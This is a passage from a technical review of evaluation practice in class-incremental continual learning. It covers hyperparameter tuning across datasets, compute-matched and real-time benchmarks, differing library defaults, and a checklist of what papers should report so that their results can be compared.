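$$(1-p)^2\,\phi_i(x)^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $\phi_i(x)$ is the feature that the weight multiplies. If $p$ is 0.9, the first factor is 0.01. If $p$ is 0.999, it is 0.000001. With the same features, the second network needs a penalty strength $\lambda$ that is 10,000 times larger to hold the weight equally firmly. Separating two digits is easy, so the network becomes very confident and its importance estimates become tiny.

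With a narrower search over penalty strengths, EWC would have ranked much lower in the task-incremental scenario. The wider search made little difference in the class-incremental scenario, where even the best penalty strength tried gave only 20.01% accuracy, about the same as fine-tuning.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Cha and Cho propose a protocol that keeps the final test data out of tuning:

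1. Build a sequence of tasks from one dataset and draw 30 random combinations of settings for each method.
2. Run each combination on five class orders.
3. Select the combination with the highest harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy. The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score.
4. Build a sequence with the same number and sizes of tasks from different data.
5. Train with the selected settings on five class orders and report the average.

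More than 8,000 experiments covered nine methods that train from scratch and six that use a pretrained network. The second dataset was either a separate half of the same collection as the first or a different collection.

The main question was whether FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, recent methods that build on the idea behind DER, would keep their slight reported advantages over it. The table shows results in percent for ten tasks of ten ImageNet classes each, with 2,000 stored images. It omits BEEF because some of its training runs failed numerically.

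| Method | Final accuracy, tuning data | Final accuracy, new data | Average incremental accuracy, tuning data | Average incremental accuracy, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiC | 54.22 | 58.77 | 67.31 | 71.81 |
| WA | 54.67 | 59.89 | 69.54 | 72.93 |
| PODNet | 55.35 | 57.48 | 68.74 | 71.76 |
| DER | 63.31 | 70.23 | 72.93 | 77.12 |
| FOSTER | 58.36 | 61.46 | 71.99 | 68.41 |
| MEMO | 57.91 | 61.94 | 71.25 | 71.35 |

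Cha and Cho conclude that the newer methods generalise much worse than older ones such as WA, BiC and PODNet. Average incremental accuracy supports this for FOSTER, which drops from second place to last. But FOSTER and MEMO still have higher final accuracy than all three older methods on the new data.

FOSTER and MEMO already trailed DER on the tuning data, even with the methods' original settings, so the switch to new data also doesn't explain why they trail. Differences in code or in the choice of classes could have removed the newer methods' advantage before the second phase began. The new data did widen DER's lead in final accuracy, from about 5 points to between 8 and 9. BEEF, however, lost its lead in a test with a large first task, going from 2.5 points ahead of DER on the tuning data to 0.7 points behind on the new data.

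Complex methods may also have been at a disadvantage because they have more settings to tune. The search tried 30 random combinations for each method, but the listed options allow 5,000 combinations for plain replay and 50 million for FOSTER. A poor result for FOSTER could mean that its settings don't transfer or that the search never found good ones.

Another pair of experiments gives cleaner evidence because only the tuning data differs. Both experiments tested methods on the same 50 CIFAR-100 classes, with 25 in the first task and five in each of five later tasks. The researchers tuned the methods on the other 50 CIFAR-100 classes in one experiment and on 50 ImageNet classes in the other. The scores are final accuracies.

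| Method | Tuned on CIFAR-100 | Tuned on ImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.00% | 42.28% | −5.7 points |
| iCaRL | 46.09% | 40.24% | −5.9 points |
| BiC | 58.22% | 39.65% | −18.6 points |
| WA | 61.37% | 56.14% | −5.2 points |
| PODNet | 62.62% | 61.33% | −1.3 points |
| DER | 67.98% | 64.76% | −3.2 points |
| FOSTER | 66.45% | 65.31% | −1.1 points |
| MEMO | 64.64% | 50.58% | −14.1 points |

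BiC goes from 10 points ahead of plain replay to almost 3 behind, and MEMO falls below WA. This is strong evidence that tuning can change rankings. The test is fairly harsh, because someone who knew the real images would be as small as CIFAR's would probably tune on small images.

Methods with pretrained networks also differed in how much their scores depended on the tuning data. On 20 tasks of five ImageNet-R classes each, EASE, which adds small trainable modules for each task, scored 75.16% when tuned on other ImageNet-R classes and 67.17% when tuned on birds. RanPAC scored 76.15% and 74.53%, so its lead over EASE grew from about 1 point to about 7. L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt each changed by less than 0.3 points.

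RanPAC wasn't always reliable, although class order hardly affected it in Lai and colleagues' tests. After it was tuned on ImageNet-R, its final accuracy averaged 38.53% on 20 tasks from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often mislabel, with a standard deviation of 31 points over five class orders. EASE's final accuracy was 53.99%. RanPAC's average incremental accuracy was higher than EASE's, at 67.65% compared with 64.11%, which suggests that some RanPAC runs collapsed late in training.

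### Is the first task enough for tuning?

Another study found much smaller effects. Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, compared five ways to choose settings:

- Use all the tasks, as most papers do.
- Use only the first task, then keep the same settings.
- Choose new settings for each task using its own validation images.
- Choose new settings for each task using validation images from every task so far.
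- Choose new settings for each task using its validation images and some images from the replay memory.

The experiments tested five replay methods, with 5,120 stored images, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CORe50 and Tiny-ImageNet. With ten tasks and 90 combinations of settings, choosing the settings on the first task requires about 100 rounds of training on a task, while the usual procedure requires about 900.

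Lee and colleagues report that choosing hyperparameters on only the first task lowered class-incremental accuracy by an average of 0.62 points compared with using the whole sequence. The average calculated from their printed results is 0.79 points, but iCaRL's CORe50 scores are identical to its CIFAR-100 scores, which looks like a copying error. On sequences with tasks of different sizes, the average drop was 0.39 points. The choice of hyperparameters still mattered, as DER++'s accuracy varied widely between combinations.

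The procedure that uses the replay memory scored about 3 points below the usual one on average, so the paper's conclusion that all five procedures perform similarly is too generous to it. The network has already trained on the images in that memory, so they are a poor test of what it remembers.

Rankings can also change even when average losses are small. On Tiny-ImageNet, DER++ ranked second of five methods with the usual procedure, scoring 39.89%, but fourth with settings from the first task, scoring 35.98%. With those settings, the methods in second to fourth place were within a point of one another.

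The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues chose settings on part of the same dataset and varied only the learning rate and up to two other settings. Cha and Cho varied many more settings and often switched to a different dataset. Their largest losses came from switching datasets, so choosing settings on the first task is a reasonable default when later tasks will resemble it.

EWC's penalty strength can't be tuned on the first task alone, because there are no old weights to protect yet and every strength gives the same result. Tuning it requires at least a second task, or a simulated sequence like the one in the two-phase protocol.

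### When every method gets the same compute budget

Most benchmarks limit stored data but not training time. Prabhu and colleagues instead let learners keep every old image but gave them a fixed amount of computation at each stage.

One class-incremental test began with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1K in memory and a network already pretrained on them. Another 1,000 classes then arrived in 20 stages of 60,000 images. At each stage, the simplest method could make 400 updates of 1,500 images each, or 600,000 images in total. That was 40% of the available data at the fifth stage and 25% at the last.

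Methods that needed more compute per update got fewer updates. Distillation also runs images through the old network, so it got 267 updates, while methods that examine many stored images before choosing which to replay got 200. The baseline drew equal numbers of images from each class and used the ordinary classification loss.

No method clearly beat this baseline. In the class-incremental test, its accuracy averaged 64.9% across all stages, while the best distillation method averaged 64.0%. Choosing replay images by clustering their features did significantly worse than random selection. Corrections for the output layer's bias didn't help either, though BiC came close to the baseline.

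These additions usually improve on plain replay, so this result changes the ranking, though the difference for distillation is small. Computation may not have caused the change, because the researchers also removed the memory limit. Distillation and bias correction mainly compensate for having few old images, so they help less when a learner can use all of them.

The landmark experiment tested the effect of computation more directly by varying the budget. Increasing the number of updates per stage from 40 to 400 reduced the baseline's final lead over distillation from 11.41 points to 3.85.

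### When the stream doesn't wait

In real-time evaluation, a slow method misses data. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) sets the stream's speed so that ER can train on every batch. A method that takes twice as long can train on only every second batch, and the latest finished version of its network classifies new images in the meantime.

The experiments used 39 million time-stamped photographs from the CLOC dataset, which the network had to assign to 712 locations. The score was online accuracy, measured on each new batch before the network trained on it. The experiments also included a stream slow enough for every method to keep up. Faster methods would then be idle for part of the time, so each slower method was compared with a version of ER that used the spare time for extra training.

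The table gives online accuracy in percent for the fast CLOC stream and the slow CIFAR-100 stream. PoLRS trains three copies of the network to adjust the learning rate, and GSS is designed to store a varied set of images.

| Method | Cost relative to ER | CLOC, fast stream | CIFAR-100, slow stream | ER with equal computation, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 1 | 20.27 | 13.62 | 13.62 |
| ER-ACE | 1 | 19.42 | 14.42 | 13.62 |
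| LwF | 1.33 | 18.69 | 15.14 | 14.79 |
| RWalk | 2 | 16.07 | 14.56 | 16.35 |
| ER-MIR | 2.5 | 11.89 | 17.73 | 17.37 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 13.59 | 12.41 | 18.45 |
| GSS | 6 | 9.10 | 16.45 | 17.09 |

On the fast stream, the ranking of methods almost exactly follows the amount of computation they need. On the slow stream, five of the six other methods beat ordinary ER. Once ER gets equal computation, only ER-ACE, LwF and ER-MIR still lead, each by less than a point. RWalk and GSS appear to improve on ER only because they train for longer, so equalising computation changes the ranking as well as the scores.

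These streams don't introduce classes in separate tasks. CLOC's photographs arrive in chronological order, and the researchers shuffled CIFAR-100 so that all its classes arrived mixed. CLOC may also favour ER because consecutive photographs can be related, as Ghunaim and colleagues acknowledge.

Online accuracy measures adaptation to new data rather than forgetting. The researchers also tested each final CLOC network on held-out photographs from earlier in the stream. They call the resulting accuracy backward transfer, although it is not a change in accuracy. On the slow stream, GSS beat ordinary ER by 1.5 points and ER-MIR beat it by 0.7. On the fast stream, every method was within about a point of ER, including GSS, whose online accuracy was less than half ER's.

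## What must a paper state for its results to be comparable?

To compare two class-incremental results, a reader needs to know which classes each task contained, what the learner could store, which network it started from, how the researchers tuned it and which formula they used for the score. A results table can leave out nearly all of this. Shared code libraries help, but their defaults differ, so naming the library isn't enough.

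### Two papers with the same benchmark name

Suppose two invented papers both report results on "class-incremental Split CIFAR-100":

| | Setting | Stored images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 10 steps | 2,000 | 65.4% |
| Paper B | 10 steps | 2,000 | 62.0 ± 1.3% |

Paper A seems to have the better method, by 3.4 points. But the experiments differ in five ways:

| Choice | Paper A | Paper B | Can a reader tell from the results? |
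|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Ten tasks of 10 classes | 50 classes, then ten tasks of 5 | No, both count as "10 steps" |
| Memory | 2,000 images at every stage | 20 images per class | No, both end with 2,000 |
| Class order | One order | Five random orders | Only a hint, from the ± |
| Starting network | Random weights | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | No |
| Metric | Average over all stages | Accuracy after the last task | No, both are "accuracy" |

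The ± is ambiguous because it could come from five training runs on a single class order. The memory column also doesn't show that, when the second task begins, Paper A's network can replay 2,000 old images while Paper B's can replay 1,000.

Suppose Paper A's accuracies after its ten tasks were 88, 80, 74, 69, 65, 61, 58, 55, 53 and 51%. Their average is the reported 65.4%, but the last is 51%, so Paper B leads by 11 points on final accuracy, the measure it used. The split alone could account for most of that lead, since iCaRL's final accuracy rose by about 10 points when Masana and colleagues moved it from Paper A's split to Paper B's. Pretraining could account for the rest, so the lead doesn't show that Paper B has the better method.

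If a paper reports accuracy after every stage, readers can calculate both its final accuracy and its average accuracy across stages. They would have to rerun the experiment to get results for a different class split, class order or starting network.

### What benchmarks leave open

A benchmark's name may not settle these questions. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 continual learning benchmarks, from Split MNIST to text sequences for training language models, and recorded which properties each standard protocol specifies. They chose widely used examples and don't claim to cover the whole field.

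| Property | The 14 benchmarks | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the data in a task | Only one states which factors vary | Gives a number of classes, anywhere from 2 to 50 |
| Presentation of the data | All state the general scheme, but the exact order often changes between runs | One block per task, usually in a new order for each run |
| Similarity of the tasks | Several state how they build the tasks, but only two grade or measure the similarity | Tasks share no classes, but may or may not contain similar ones |
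| Task identity at test time | All fix it, though not always explicitly | Given or withheld, depending on the scenario |
| Task boundaries in training | All fix whether the learner gets a signal, though not always explicitly | Given |

The range from 2 to 50 classes per task covers very different problems. When 100 classes are split into two tasks of 50, 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs of classes share a task, compared with only 50 pairs when the classes are split into 50 tasks of two.

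The meaning of "task" varies even more across benchmarks. Korte and colleagues point out that a task can be telling two handwritten digits apart or learning a whole dataset of written instructions. An average forgetting score "per task" therefore means little when compared across benchmarks that differ this much.

Split CIFAR-100 is best understood as a procedure for generating task sequences. Korte and colleagues conclude that a comparison on one benchmark reveals differences between methods, but that the finding applies only to that benchmark. To extend it to another setting, a reader would need a value for every property on which the two settings differ.

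Some of the properties a paper should state, such as the breadth of its data, are hard to report because they have no standard measure. For Split CIFAR-100, a paper can partly solve this by listing the classes in each task for every run, which takes only 100 numbers per run. Other researchers can then repeat the exact sequence or calculate the similarity between its tasks with any measure, including the one EDGE uses.

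### A ranking that changed under common rules

Differences in protocol can also cause published methods to be ranked in the wrong order. *Does Prior Data Matter?* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, ICCV workshop, 2025) retested eight methods for few-shot class-incremental learning, a special case in which the first task has plenty of images but each later class has only a few. Its CIFAR-100 experiment starts with 60 classes, then adds five more in each of eight further tasks, with five training images per new class.

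The researchers found that the original experiments were unfair in two ways. First, five of the eight methods had used test images during training. Many papers in this area pick the best epoch of the first task by its test accuracy, and some tune their settings on the final test set, which includes classes the learner hasn't yet been trained on. Second, a method called YourSelf learned partly from a teacher network that required the total number of classes in advance.

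To correct this, Kim, Hwang and colleagues set aside a tenth of the original training images for validation and replaced YourSelf's teacher with one trained under the same rules as everything else. For methods that retrain the whole network on later tasks, they used the weights from the last epoch, because five images per class are too few to spare any for validation. They also moved all eight methods into one codebase.

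| Rank | Published results | Common rules | Final accuracy under common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YourSelf | SAVC | 54.7% |
| 2 | SAVC | LIMIT | 49.7% |
| 3 | S3C | YourSelf | 48.5% |
| 4 | WaRP | WaRP | 47.1% |
| 5 | TEEN | FACT | 42.4% |
| 6 | LIMIT | TEEN | 41.7% |
| 7 | FACT | S3C | 41.3% |
| 8 | CEC | CEC | 39.7% |

Only WaRP and CEC kept their places. S3C fell four places and LIMIT rose four.

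The bottom four methods are within 3 points of one another, and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so their order could easily change again. The order also depends on the metric, since CEC overtakes S3C when accuracy is averaged over all nine stages.

The use of test images doesn't explain the changes in ranking well. LIMIT, one of the five methods that had used them, rose more than any other method, but together the five gained as many places as they lost. The researchers changed the rules and the code at the same time, so either could have moved a method. They also left one difference in architecture, since YourSelf uses a transformer while the others use a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100.

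Even under common rules, the ranking of methods changed from one dataset to another. LIMIT came second on CIFAR-100, fourth on miniImageNet, which has larger photographs, and last on a dataset of 200 bird species.

These rankings are hard to carry over between few-shot and ordinary class-incremental learning because the settings differ. Joint training is normally the upper reference, but in this few-shot test it scored 48.1%, below three of the eight methods. It reached 78.8% on the first 60 classes and 1.9% on the 40 new ones, because the new classes had so few images. Adding three techniques for unbalanced data raised its overall accuracy to 55.3%, higher than any of the eight methods. A paper must therefore describe its joint-training baseline as well as its own method.

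### What CLEVA-Compass asks for

In *CLEVA-Compass*, Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021) proposed the Continual Learning EValuation Assessment Compass, a chart that shows at a glance what a continual learning experiment involved.

The inner part is a star-shaped diagram of the setup. Its points include whether the learner updates online, stores old examples, uses a generative model or several networks, knows the task boundaries, or may meet unknown classes. For each point that applies, authors mark an inner circle if the method handles it with supervision and an outer circle if it doesn't need supervision.

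The outer part lists 15 measures, and authors mark the ones they report:

- **Training:** data per task, task order, number of optimisation steps, amount of generated data and amount of stored data.
- **Cost:** number of parameters, memory, computing time, communication between machines and multiply-accumulate operations, which count arithmetic independently of the hardware.
- **Results and test conditions:** scores for each task, forgetting, backward transfer, forward transfer (the effect of earlier tasks on later ones) and openness (how much of the data may be unknown or corrupted).

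Mundt and colleagues give a reason for each. For example, replay becomes trivial as the memory approaches the size of the original dataset, and continual learning in general becomes trivial if a method can keep adding separate networks. The number of optimisation steps helps a reader judge whether training had converged.

The chart has been filled in for five methods, all first tested on similar image datasets. FedWeIT learns across several machines and is designed to limit communication between them. OSAKA updates online and may encounter unknown classes. A table of forgetting scores would omit these differences and encourage readers to make a comparison that makes little sense.

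The chart is also meant to record only what researchers have tested. Mundt and colleagues complain that surveys often suggest, without evidence, that methods might work without task information. They add that later experiments found some of these methods couldn't.

The chart is more useful for spotting omissions than for describing a protocol. A mark for "stored data" means that the paper reports the amount, but the chart doesn't give the amount or the rule. If Papers A and B both reported every measure, their outer rings would be identical. Mundt and colleagues recommend using the chart alongside a general checklist for machine learning papers, which covers details such as random seeds and standard deviations.

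None of the 15 measures covers pretraining or the data used for tuning. The effect of pretraining also depends on the split. Feillet and colleagues (2025) report in *A Reality Check on Pre-Training for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* that adding classes from another dataset to the initial training improves results when the first task has few classes but has little effect otherwise. The same pretraining could therefore improve results much more on Paper A's split than on Paper B's.

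### What shared code fixes

Shared libraries reduce one source of variation by giving researchers the same implementation of each method. They settle fewer of the other choices than their users might expect. Two popular ones, PyCIL and Mammoth, handle CIFAR-100 differently:

| Choice | PyCIL | Mammoth |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The user sets the size of the first task and of later tasks | Ten tasks of 10 classes by default |
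| Class order | Random order from seed 1993 by default | The dataset's own order by default |
| Memory | The user sets a total, which all classes seen so far share equally | The user sets the buffer size |
| Batch size and passes | In the Python file for each method | Defaults that come with the dataset |

CIFAR-100 numbers its classes alphabetically, so Mammoth's default first task runs from apples to bottles. PyCIL's contains ten classes picked by the shuffle.

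In PyCIL, the seed determines the class order, so an average over three seeds covers three orders. According to Mammoth's *Utils* page, its seeds are random unless the user sets one, and they affect the class order only if the user switches shuffling on. Three default Mammoth runs therefore use the same order, and their standard deviation reflects only ordinary training variation, whereas a standard deviation over three PyCIL seeds also includes the effect of class order.

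Two methods run in the same library may still train for different numbers of passes over the data. PyCIL, for example, sets this number in each method's own file, so a researcher comparing them has to check that the values match.

Mammoth and FACIL (the framework Masana and colleagues released with their comparison of thirteen methods) both score each class-incremental experiment with and without the task identity. According to its *Datasets* page, Mammoth tests the same trained network twice, and the second time it restricts the answers to the classes of the correct task. Training is the same for both scores, so the second isn't equivalent to a true task-incremental experiment, where each task may train only its own outputs.

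Avalanche is the most general of the four. *Avalanche* (Carta, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) describes a library with ready-made benchmarks, tools for building new ones, and plugins that add replay or EWC to an ordinary training loop. The library can record accuracy after every batch, task or full test, as well as memory and processor use. Its developers regularly rerun some of the standard methods to check that the results still match the literature, which helps catch errors introduced as the code changes. Users still choose the split, the storage rule and most other settings.

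A benchmark's name can also mean different things in different libraries. "Split CIFAR-100" is 10 tasks of 10 classes in Mammoth but 20 tasks of 5 classes in CL-Gym's source code. A third library, Continuum, lets users set the class order and warns that learning dogs before cats may give vastly different results from learning cats first.

Lomonaco, Pellegrini and colleagues introduced Avalanche in 2021 as a shared codebase for the field. *LibContinual* (2025) still describes methods as scattered across separate codebases and inconsistently evaluated, and it proposes another library to fix this. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *C3Box*, make the same complaint about methods based on CLIP and offer a toolbox modelled on PyCIL. Each of these tools may well make its own users' results easier to compare, but it also adds another set of defaults.

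### One protocol or many?

The obvious remedy is for everyone to use the same protocol, so that a researcher can compare a new score with every earlier one without rerunning anything. Korte and colleagues criticise the standard benchmarks, but also say that they are reproducible, take few resources to run, and have produced much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting.

Under a fixed protocol, a method can score well because it happens to suit that protocol. Kim and Han describe their high-scoring method, which learns no new features after a large first task, as an exploit that exposes a major flaw in the field's research. A fixed class order carries a similar risk. If a researcher tries twenty versions of a method on the order from seed 1993 and publishes the best, that version may have scored highest partly because it suits that order. Tuning on one dataset and testing on another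 guards against some of this.

Mundt and colleagues call the search for one strict set of requirements "ill-posed" because different applications need different tests. They would let researchers choose their own, provided they disclose the details. They are right that applications differ, since a hospital that must delete its scans has a different problem from a robot with a full hard drive. But disclosure doesn't make results comparable. If Papers A and B disclosed everything, a reader would learn that 65.4% and 62.0% measure different things, but still wouldn't know which method was better.

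A shared reference experiment is therefore worth keeping, as long as papers also run others. Each paper could test its method and the main competitors on one common configuration, then on at least one other that differs in a way likely to affect the results. For a method tested with a large first task, the obvious second configuration has the same number of classes in every task. If Paper B had also trained from random weights on ten tasks of 10 classes, a reader could have compared its results with Paper A's after matching the metric and the memory rule.

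The common configuration should also fix how researchers draw class orders, but not the orders themselves. Researchers would draw new orders for each paper, use them for all the methods in it, and publish them. Scores from different papers would be slightly noisier, but no method could benefit for years from one favorable order. The main drawback is the computation required, because two configurations with five orders each take ten training runs per method.

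### A reporting checklist

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the learner gets the task identity, in training and at test time | EWC scored 99% on Split MNIST when told the task at test time and 21% when it had to choose among all ten digits. |
| The classes in each task, in order, for every run | "10 steps" can describe two different splits, and a full list also reveals the class order. |
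| Whether classes return or tasks overlap | One competition method fell from 41% to 3% when classes stopped returning. |
| The storage rule and total memory, including saved networks | Two rules that both end with 2,000 images can differ tenfold early in training, and one saved network can take the space of 603 images. |
| The starting network and its pretraining data | Simple class averages on a frozen pretrained network reached 84% on Split CIFAR-100. |
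| Which outputs each training step updates | On Split MNIST, training only the current task's outputs raised fine-tuning from 20% to at least 33%. |
| The tuning data, the settings tried and the final values | BiC lost 19 points when its tuning data came from a different dataset. |
| Passes over the data, number of updates and total computation | Going from one pass to five increased an unprotected network's loss on old tasks from 8 to 40 points. |
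| The formula for each score, with the full accuracy matrix | Papers use "average accuracy" for at least two quantities, and the matrix lets readers calculate both, along with forgetting. |
| The number of runs, and what changed between them | A standard deviation over training seeds doesn't include the effect of class order. |
| Fine-tuning and joint-training scores from the same setup | Joint training on CIFAR-100 scored 50% in one study and 69% in another, so a method's score needs its own reference points. |
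| The code version and the full configuration | Defaults differ between libraries and can change when a library is updated. |
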